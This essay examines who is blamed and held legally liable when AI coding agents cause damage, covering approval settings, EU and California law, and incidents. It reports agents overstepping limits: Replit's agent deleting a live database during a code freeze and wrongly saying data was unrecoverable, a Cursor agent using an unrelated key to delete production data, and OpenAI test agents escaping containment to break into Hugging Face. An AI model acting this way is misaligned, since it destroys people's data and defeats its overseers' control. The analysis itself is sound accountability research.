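Settings give the agent user the most extra control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't read them all first, so she should decide in advance what the agent may never reveal and when it must ask her, then inspect its records and adjust the rules. In their view, she must answer for the results even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

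This resembles tracing, which looks for responsibility in an earlier choice. It fits Ruth well because she could have kept the agent away from the shared server. That gave her a little of the control that a car's maker has and its driver mostly lacks. But a user who set reasonable limits that the agent got around would deserve little blame.

Programmers don't always choose their own approval settings, though. According to Anthropic, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A programmer whose employer picks the settings and also wants twice the output is closer to an airline pilot than to a private driver. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so supervising an agent is a large part of the job for many of them.

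Some users also lack the knowledge to supervise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has the power to change it, and that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. A user who can't read shell commands can refuse any of them but doesn't know which ones to refuse. She is in a worse position than Ruth was in the car, because Ruth needed no special knowledge to recognise a truck.

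### The companies' case

The companies can reply that the user knows the task, grants the access and can refuse. No company can know, for example, that some old folders matter to Ruth's colleagues. OpenAI's clause uses the same reasoning, since it starts from the user's decisions about "what access, authority, and instructions" to give.

Anthropic's data offer some support. In most of the failures the company examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The person who asks for something to be cleaned up is best placed to know whether the request includes permission to delete it.

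A company could add that it can't insure every customer for $20 a month. Whether it can depends on how often things go wrong. If one user in 10,000 lost $50,000 each year, covering the losses would cost $5 per user a year. If one in 100 did, it would cost $500, more than twice the annual subscription.

The argument is weaker when the agent goes beyond its instructions. In one example based on Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user knew her task and had granted the access, but she had not asked the agent to delete that job. The terms make her as responsible for such an action as for one she requested.

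The power to refuse is also a poor safeguard if the company knows that people rarely use it well. Tesla had records of McGee's 23 strikeouts, and Anthropic found in an experiment that 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. Anthropic responded by adding a better check and making it the default, which is roughly what a maker should do under the shared-fault view. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is reasonable because someone who sees five important prompts a day will probably read them more carefully than someone who sees sixty.

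But a company that makes more of the decisions also has more control over the results. If the classifier lets through a deletion without showing it to Ruth, she has no more chance to refuse it than a driver has to stop a car that swerves at the last moment. She might still have to explain why she gave the agent access to the server.

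## Who was blamed when AI agents and tools did damage

Ruth approved the command that deleted her team's folders, so her colleagues would have an obvious person to blame. In the best-known incidents involving AI agents, there is no sign that a human approved the harmful step itself, and people disagreed much more about whose fault it was.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people make software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025), and he had announced a freeze, during which it was supposed to change nothing. The agent deleted his live database anyway, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

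Lemkin had given the agent access to the app and its data, but he had forbidden in advance the kind of action it took. A driver's brake pedal works whatever the car's software is doing, but apparently nothing protected Lemkin's database except the agent's compliance with his instruction.

Lemkin complained on X, and Replit accepted the blame. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV's *AI Tool Deletes Startup's Code, Then Covers It Up. CEO Issues Apology*. Over a weekend, Replit also began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. The NDTV article also mentions a planning mode in which the agent can only chat.

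Not everybody treated Lemkin as blameless. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* took the episode as a warning that people who build software this way might "overestimate or misunderstand" what agents can do. The warning fits Lemkin in one respect, since he relied on an instruction as if it were a technical restriction. But he had little reason to expect the agent to ignore it.

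### Amazon and its Kiro coding tool

In mid-December 2025, a system used by Amazon's cloud customers was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* cites four people who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

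Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the newspaper it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Gizmodo.

Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the system by hand, but the risk depends on how likely a person or an agent is to do so. Suppose an engineer with too much access would delete a live system once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent would do it once in 500. The same permissions mistake would then be 20 times as likely per task to lead to a deletion with an agent. Amazon's statement that the problem could occur with any developer tool would still be true, but it would leave out most of the risk.

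The "user" was also an Amazon employee, working with Amazon's tool under Amazon's access rules. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes how Amazon's leaders set developers a goal of 80% weekly use of AI coding tools and closely tracked adoption, so the engineer may not have had much choice about using the agent.

Kroll and colleagues argue that many approaches to AI safety end up "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers" or to the people who use the tools. Amazon's explanation fits that description. Its remedy doesn't, because the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which gives a colleague a chance to catch an engineer's mistake.

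Outsiders can't check much of this. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. It is unclear whether Kiro asked anyone before deleting the environment. Amazon said that Kiro requests authorisation by default but that the employee had broader permissions than usual, according to Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, a summary of press coverage. If so, the company had an approval step and this employee's access bypassed it. Whether that was the employee's fault depends on who set the permissions, which Amazon has not explained.

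Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud service "entirely false". The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Gizmodo noted that the second incident had not affected any service that customers use.

### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to run their bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the real system, when its login details didn't match. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent searched for another key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to tell the hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the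 newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

Nobody at PocketOS had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane's team had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He writes that they would never have stored it if they had known. The team was like Duff's visitor, who opens the door without knowing about the vase, although a careful company might have checked what the key could do.

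Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its advertised safeguards and Railway for carrying out the command without asking for confirmation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent was a "rogue customer AI" with a key that had full permissions (quoted in Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By calling it a "customer AI", Cooper associated the agent with Crane rather than Railway. But he also admitted that the command had gone through an old route that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions.

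Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab went further in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, conceding that although customers could create keys with narrower powers, the process did not make that choice obvious, and the easiest path produced a key that could do too much. Crane makes the harsher claim that every Railway key had full powers. They agree that this key did, and that Railway had not made its powers clear.

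| Decision that made the loss possible | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Keeping a powerful key in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS |
| Making it easy to create such a key by accident | Railway |
| Carrying out a deletion immediately, with no way to undo it | Railway |
| Giving the agent written rules without a mechanism to enforce them | Cursor and PocketOS |

If any of these parties had chosen differently, the agent would probably have done much less damage. Railway restored the data within half an hour after Cooper contacted Crane. Within days, it also began letting customers reverse any deletion for 48 hours.

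Many people blamed Crane. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that when one accused him of blaming everyone except PocketOS, he asked whether a driver is at fault for missing airbags just because he had the accident. The comparison is good, but it supports sharing the fault. Crane seems to accept this, because he then said "We owned our mistake", meaning the key on the computer.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation blamed the loss partly on a decision to give an agent access to the live system. According to Crane, nobody made that decision. His team left the key where the agent could get it, which is a different and probably less serious kind of carelessness.

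The rental businesses had even less control than Crane. They paid PocketOS and had not chosen Cursor or Railway. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane, himself a victim in his dealings with his suppliers, was therefore responsible to these customers. He spent the weekend helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails.

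### What an agent's confession is worth

Both agents produced text that read like an admission of guilt. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane presented the list as a confession.

These texts are poor evidence about causes, because an agent's explanation can be persuasive without being accurate. Replit's agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover his data, but Vanlightly recounts that he tried anyway and got it back. Since the agent was wrong about that, there is little reason to trust its account of why it acted as it did.

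An agent's confession can also distract from the people who made the decisions. "I violated every principle I was given" sounds like something a guilty employee would write, so readers can more easily forget the company that built the agent and the user who left the key unsecured.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident in July 2026 involved no ordinary user. The company was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part, with no human directing them, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

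OpenAI's staff ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. That may be a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it makes containing the test more important. Nobody had permitted the agents to leave the test environment, but its containment had a flaw.

State officials blamed OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena over a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in the press release *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

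On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about safety. He wants a court to impose penalties, change the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones (San Jose Inside; Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a statement, he blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety and called the attack one of 80 known incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these claims.

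OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a stronger objection to suing OpenAI alone than to the charge itself. OpenAI had more reason to expect the problem if the other labs had already noticed it by July, but the attack would be harder to call foreseeable if they noticed it only afterwards.

OpenAI could perhaps have blamed a misconfiguration, as Amazon did. Somebody set up the test environment, and an environment that lets agents out is at least as misconfigured as an account with too many permissions. OpenAI's public statement instead described models that were powerful and persistent enough to exploit weak points unless the company had sufficient safeguards. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' reasoning, all of which are the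 company's own responsibility.

An attempt to blame one researcher for a spectacular attack on another firm would probably have failed anyway, because few people would believe that a single employee's setting explained what 700 agents did.

### Loan officers who explain the computer's decision

Most people who answer for an AI system's work will never appear in the news. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each, and sorted the workers' AI systems by who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

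The six doctors still made the final decision, so it was reasonable for them to answer for it. The five bankers and loan officers, by contrast, had to explain to customers why software had approved or rejected their loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me", one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell them he didn't know why.

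Two branch managers described bankruptcies that had followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. They thought the software had missed something important, but they had few ways to flag this in the system. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", which is close to what Elish described. These bankers hadn't made the decision at all, whereas the banker in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments shared the work with the AI.

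The other five worked in management or under software that assigned their tasks. One recruiting director could reject the AI's recommendation, but said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". If she followed bad advice, she would not be alone in the mistake. This gave her the same reason to go along with the AI as the doctors had in the chemotherapy experiment.

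The study is suggestive but small. Only five of the 16 workers had to explain decisions that a machine had made. All five worked in finance, so their difficulties may come from lending and not from AI, since banks have long sent customers to clerks who didn't write the rules. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers or the managers who chose the systems. The study drew on the same sessions as a design exercise published in 2024, so the workers' software is older than today's agents. Lee and colleagues also examined what the workers needed, not whether anyone had disciplined them, and a customer who asks a loan officer for reasons does not necessarily blame her for the decision.

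### What seems to decide where the blame lands

| Incident | What the human had permitted | Who blamed whom |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Work on an app, with no changes during a freeze | Lemkin blamed Replit, which agreed |
| Kiro | Certain changes to a live system | Amazon blamed user error; the Financial Times' sources pointed to the tool |
| PocketOS | A routine task in a test environment | Crane blamed Railway and Cursor; Railway blamed the customer's AI and partly itself; others blamed Crane |
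| Hugging Face | A hacking test that was supposed to stay isolated | State officials blamed OpenAI |

People who visibly allowed something are the easiest to blame. Amazon could point to an account with the wrong permissions, and Crane's critics could point to the key. Lemkin had forbidden any changes, and OpenAI's agents had no customer supervising them, so neither company had anyone easy to blame. Ruth would be easy to blame, because the log would show her approval next to the command.

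Whoever holds the records has an advantage. Lemkin posted screenshots and Crane posted the exact command, so neither had to rely on a company to establish what had happened. The Amazon engineer could not show the public such evidence, at least not without risking his or her job. OpenAI also held most of the records of its incident, but this protected it less because state officials can issue subpoenas. Bonta still complains that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about it.

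Giving the first public account of an incident seems to help a user more than a company. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and most later coverage started from his version. OpenAI announced its own incident in July and was sued in November. Amazon spoke second, but the Financial Times' headline still included "user error".

Who gets blamed also depends on whether the victim is a customer or a stranger. Replit and Railway had commercial reasons to be generous to a customer with a large audience, whatever responsibility their terms placed on him. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, just as the road worker had not agreed to Ruth's driver assistance, so OpenAI could not cite a contract or a careless click. At Amazon, hardly anyone outside the company noticed the harm, so nobody had much reason to take the engineer's side.

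These explanations overlap, and four incidents are too few to tell them apart. The Hugging Face attack involved a stranger, a crime and no ordinary user, and any of these could explain why officials pursued the company.

A few publicised incidents also can't show how often agents do damage, or how often users take the blame for it. Suppose agents delete the wrong data for 1,000 people in a year. If 950 of them feel foolish, restore a backup and tell no one, while 50 are furious and post about it, someone who relied on news reports would conclude that users nearly always blame the company. The cases most like a moral crumple zone, in which an employer quietly blames a programmer, are also the least likely to become public. The Kiro incident came out only because four people talked to a reporter. To estimate these rates, researchers would need a large set of companies' internal incident reports,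 sorted by whether the recorded cause was a person, a permission or the tool.

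## Who the law holds responsible for an AI agent's actions

Suppose Ruth works for a company that runs the booking system for a chain of dental clinics. Her coding agent asks to delete what it describes as an outdated copy of the clinics' records, and she approves. It was the only copy, and the clinics lose $200,000. The clinics might sue Ruth, her employer, which deployed the agent, or the developer that built it. The relevant laws were written for different purposes, and some protect Ruth much better than others.

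### What the EU requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act has rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it safely. The developer must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

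*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. These could help an overseer who needs to show what output the system gave her.

As written, these rules protect overseers fairly well. A company that gave someone the job without the power to override the system would itself be breaking the law. But neither article excuses an overseer because her job was badly designed. A company that met its duties could even use its compliance against her, since it had trained her, warned her about automation bias and given her a stop button.

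The warning about automation bias probably helps her least. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article by Htin in a Harvard law journal, describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, but every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route.

The AI Act requires overseers to have competence and authority, and it requires systems that people can oversee effectively. Htin is therefore a little unfair to complain that laws like the Act require oversight without making sure that anyone is capable of it. But the two articles do not specify how long an overseer should have for each decision. A bank could assign one well-trained person to check 500 loan decisions a day, and a court would have to work out whether she had the "necessary support".

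The bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed might not benefit even if they worked in Europe. Credit assessment is on the high-risk list, so a bank would have to tell customers it was using such a system. But a loan officer who only explains the software's decisions may not be the person assigned to oversee it, and then nobody has to give her the authority to change those decisions.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists late technical standards as one reason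 for the delay.

The amendment also weakened a duty that applies to Ruth's employer. Companies that use any AI system, high-risk or not, previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Ruth's coding agent is probably not high-risk, because a system's intended purpose determines its category under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

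*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If that is right, companies will have to keep such agents out of high-risk work once the rules apply, which would protect overseers better than training could. The European Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

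### The EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act sets rules for companies but does not provide compensation for people who are harmed. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires the maker of a defective product to compensate the people it harms, even if the maker was careful, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, and lawyers may well argue about whether a heavily updated agent is an old product or a new one.

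The directive removes much of a maker's reason to blame the supervisor. If a product is defective, the maker's liability to the victim is not reduced even if a third party was also careless. In Florida, a maker that was 40% at fault for the road worker's $1,000,000 loss would owe him $400,000. Under the directive, it would owe him the full amount if he could show that the car was defective.

This helps the worker more than it helps Ruth, because national law may still let the maker recover some of the money from her. If she was the one hurt, her own carelessness can reduce or eliminate her compensation.

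If a victim's claim is plausible, a court can also order the company to disclose its relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the victim has shown that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules would matter most when the company holds nearly all the records, as Tesla did after McGee's crash.

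The dental clinics would get nothing under the directive, because it compensates only natural persons and covers lost data only if the data was not for professional use. If the agent had deleted a customer's family photographs, the customer could claim for the loss. He would still have to show that the agent was defective, and the developer would reply that the agent did exactly what Ruth had approved. The customer's best answer would be that a product has to be safe in any reasonably foreseeable use, and that careless approval is foreseeable, given that 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

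The rules will also differ somewhat from country to country, because each EU member has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and eight others had published bills, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Most of these laws and bills let a maker escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's bill does not. If a learning machine fails in a way that no one could have known about, as Matthias worried, a Finnish victim could therefore be paid while a German one might not be.

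Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that the EU has entirely withdrawn another proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Businesses like the clinics have to rely on national contract and negligence law.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred a company whose AI agent has done damage from arguing that the agent acted on its own. The text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm.

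The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Air Canada tried a similar one when its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

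The bill's author said the bill would hold companies that benefit from AI responsible for the harm it causes. But the word "used" also covers Ruth, and the law makes no exception for employees or consumers. If the clinics sued Ruth and the developer in California, neither could blame the agent alone, but they could still blame each other, because AB 316 lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people.

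Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill would exclude such evidence. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified that it would not. This change was reasonable, since a developer should be able to show that a user ignored a clear warning. But it also means that AB 316 does not stop a developer from blaming Ruth. When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that the AI could not legally be at fault, the jurors often moved part of its share of the blame to the user or the victim. Real jurors in California may do the same.

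Ruth would also have a decent defence. She could say that the agent had described the records as an outdated copy and that she had no reason to doubt it. The clinics would reply that she could have checked.

### How far responsibility clauses reach

Developers' terms of service typically make the user responsible for what an agent does and limit what the developer owes. In the EU, such a limit cannot reduce a claim under the Product Liability Directive, even if the injured person accepted the terms. A $120 cap would therefore not bind Ruth if a defect caused an agent to destroy her family photographs, but it might if the agent destroyed her professional work, which the directive does not cover. Other consumer law could still help her, as could an American court that found the clause too unfair to enforce.

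The developer's terms do not bind the clinics, which never accepted them. An indemnity avoids this problem by leaving the injured person's claim intact and requiring the user to reimburse the developer. The directive forbids only clauses that limit what the injured person can claim, so it does not clearly rule out an indemnity.

Ruth is safer using the agent at work than on a personal account. If her employer bought the agent, the employer agreed to the terms and would owe any indemnity, which may be the best protection she has.

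### Who pays the clinics, and who may lose a job

The clinics' easiest claim is against Ruth's employer, which had promised to look after their records. Employers are generally liable for careless mistakes their staff make at work, and keeping only one copy of the records was itself careless. Unless its contract with the clinics says otherwise, the employer could owe the whole $200,000.

It could then try to recover the money from the developer. Suppose it had paid the developer $12,000 over the past year and the terms limited claims to that amount. Even if it won, it would still lose $188,000.

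The clinics could also sue the developer directly, and the $12,000 limit would not apply to them. But they would have to prove that the developer was careless or that the agent was defective, and courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The clinics would probably prefer the simpler claim.

| | What they might owe | What they might recover | What else they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
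| Employer | $200,000 to the clinics | Up to $12,000 from the developer | Losing the client |
| Developer | Up to $12,000 to the employer, or more if the clinics sue it and win | Possibly an indemnity from the employer | Bad publicity |
| Ruth | Probably little or nothing in practice | Nothing | Her job |

The clinics or the employer might have a legal claim against Ruth, depending on local law, but she is unlikely to have $200,000. Her main risk is dismissal. None of the laws above prevents that, and in most of the United States her employer would hardly need a reason. The manager who decided to keep a single copy, or who let the agent reach it, may keep his job because the log shows only Ruth's approval. Compensation law mostly works as it should in this example, since a company pays, but Ruth still ends up in a moral crumple zone.

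### Naming a person or governing the system

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). One of them, the chief executive Amit Shah, said calling agents autonomous allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance need not fail.

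The article about the panel made two recommendations that are hard to combine. The first is to "name a human accountable for every decision", because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. The second is to "govern the system, not the agent", so that developers, deployers and the people who set an agent's task share responsibility. The vote doesn't show which recommendation matters more, because someone who thinks agents can't be responsible could support either.

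Naming a person for every decision is impractical if she is meant to check them. Checking 1,000 agent actions a day at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. If she isn't meant to check them, she is named only so that somebody can be blamed. As SmarterArticles points out, a company can put a name on a form far more easily than it can share responsibility across several organisations, so companies are likely to adopt the first recommendation.

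The two could work together if companies named people for the choices they had made. Baum and colleagues suggest something like this by separating failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which places responsibility differently. In Ruth's case, whoever let the agent reach the clinics' records and whoever skipped the backups would each answer for that choice. Ruth would answer for one careless approval rather than the whole $200,000 loss.

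### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose starting from the risk an AI system poses and whether anyone can be held to account for it. They took the idea from medieval English law, which treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
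|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

AI agents can be compared to animals. The owner of a Pomeranian or a pit bull pays for the harm it does, and pit bulls need closer regulation. The law mostly tolerated foxes. Wolves are the hard case, because regulators may find nobody to hold responsible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had an obvious owner, which California has sued, so they were more like escaped pit bulls than wolves, though Farrar gives the break-in as one version of the wolf scenario.

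The scheme is useful for identifying systems that nobody answers for. It is less helpful when several parties could be the owner, as with Ruth's agent. Her employer seems to be the owner because it uses the agent, but developers keep retraining their agents after selling them, which dog breeders don't normally do. The scheme also provides no way to decide which employee should answer for the agent once the company has paid.

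### Negligence with clearer duties

Htin would keep the ordinary law of negligence but spell out what reasonable care means. He starts from a formula that American courts often use, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a separate warning screen for deletions would cost Ruth's employer $2,000 a year and would remove a 2% annual chance of losing $200,000. The screen would prevent an expected loss of $4,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent under the formula.

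Courts struggle to apply this formula to AI, in Htin's view, because nobody knows what adequate supervision would cost. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors can't see, no amount of effort will let a doctor check the result by eye. He therefore proposes three duties:

- Deployers would have to design the overseer's job around what people can do. This includes slowing her down at important decisions and training her for the system's failures.
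- Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised safety standard.
- Both would have to monitor systems in use and report serious failures to a central database.

Htin prefers this to strict liability, partly because AI systems change after they are sold. The Product Liability Directive weakens that objection because it imposes strict liability and covers defects that arise from later software updates under the maker's control.

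The developer's duty could also turn into paperwork, because a developer that had filled in every form for a recognised standard would have a strong defence even if hardly anyone could supervise its product. The presumption wouldn't help Ruth much either, because her approval easily explains the deletion. The deployer's duty would help her more, because a court would have to consider whether her employer had made a request to delete a client's records look different from the sixty harmless requests she had approved since lunch.
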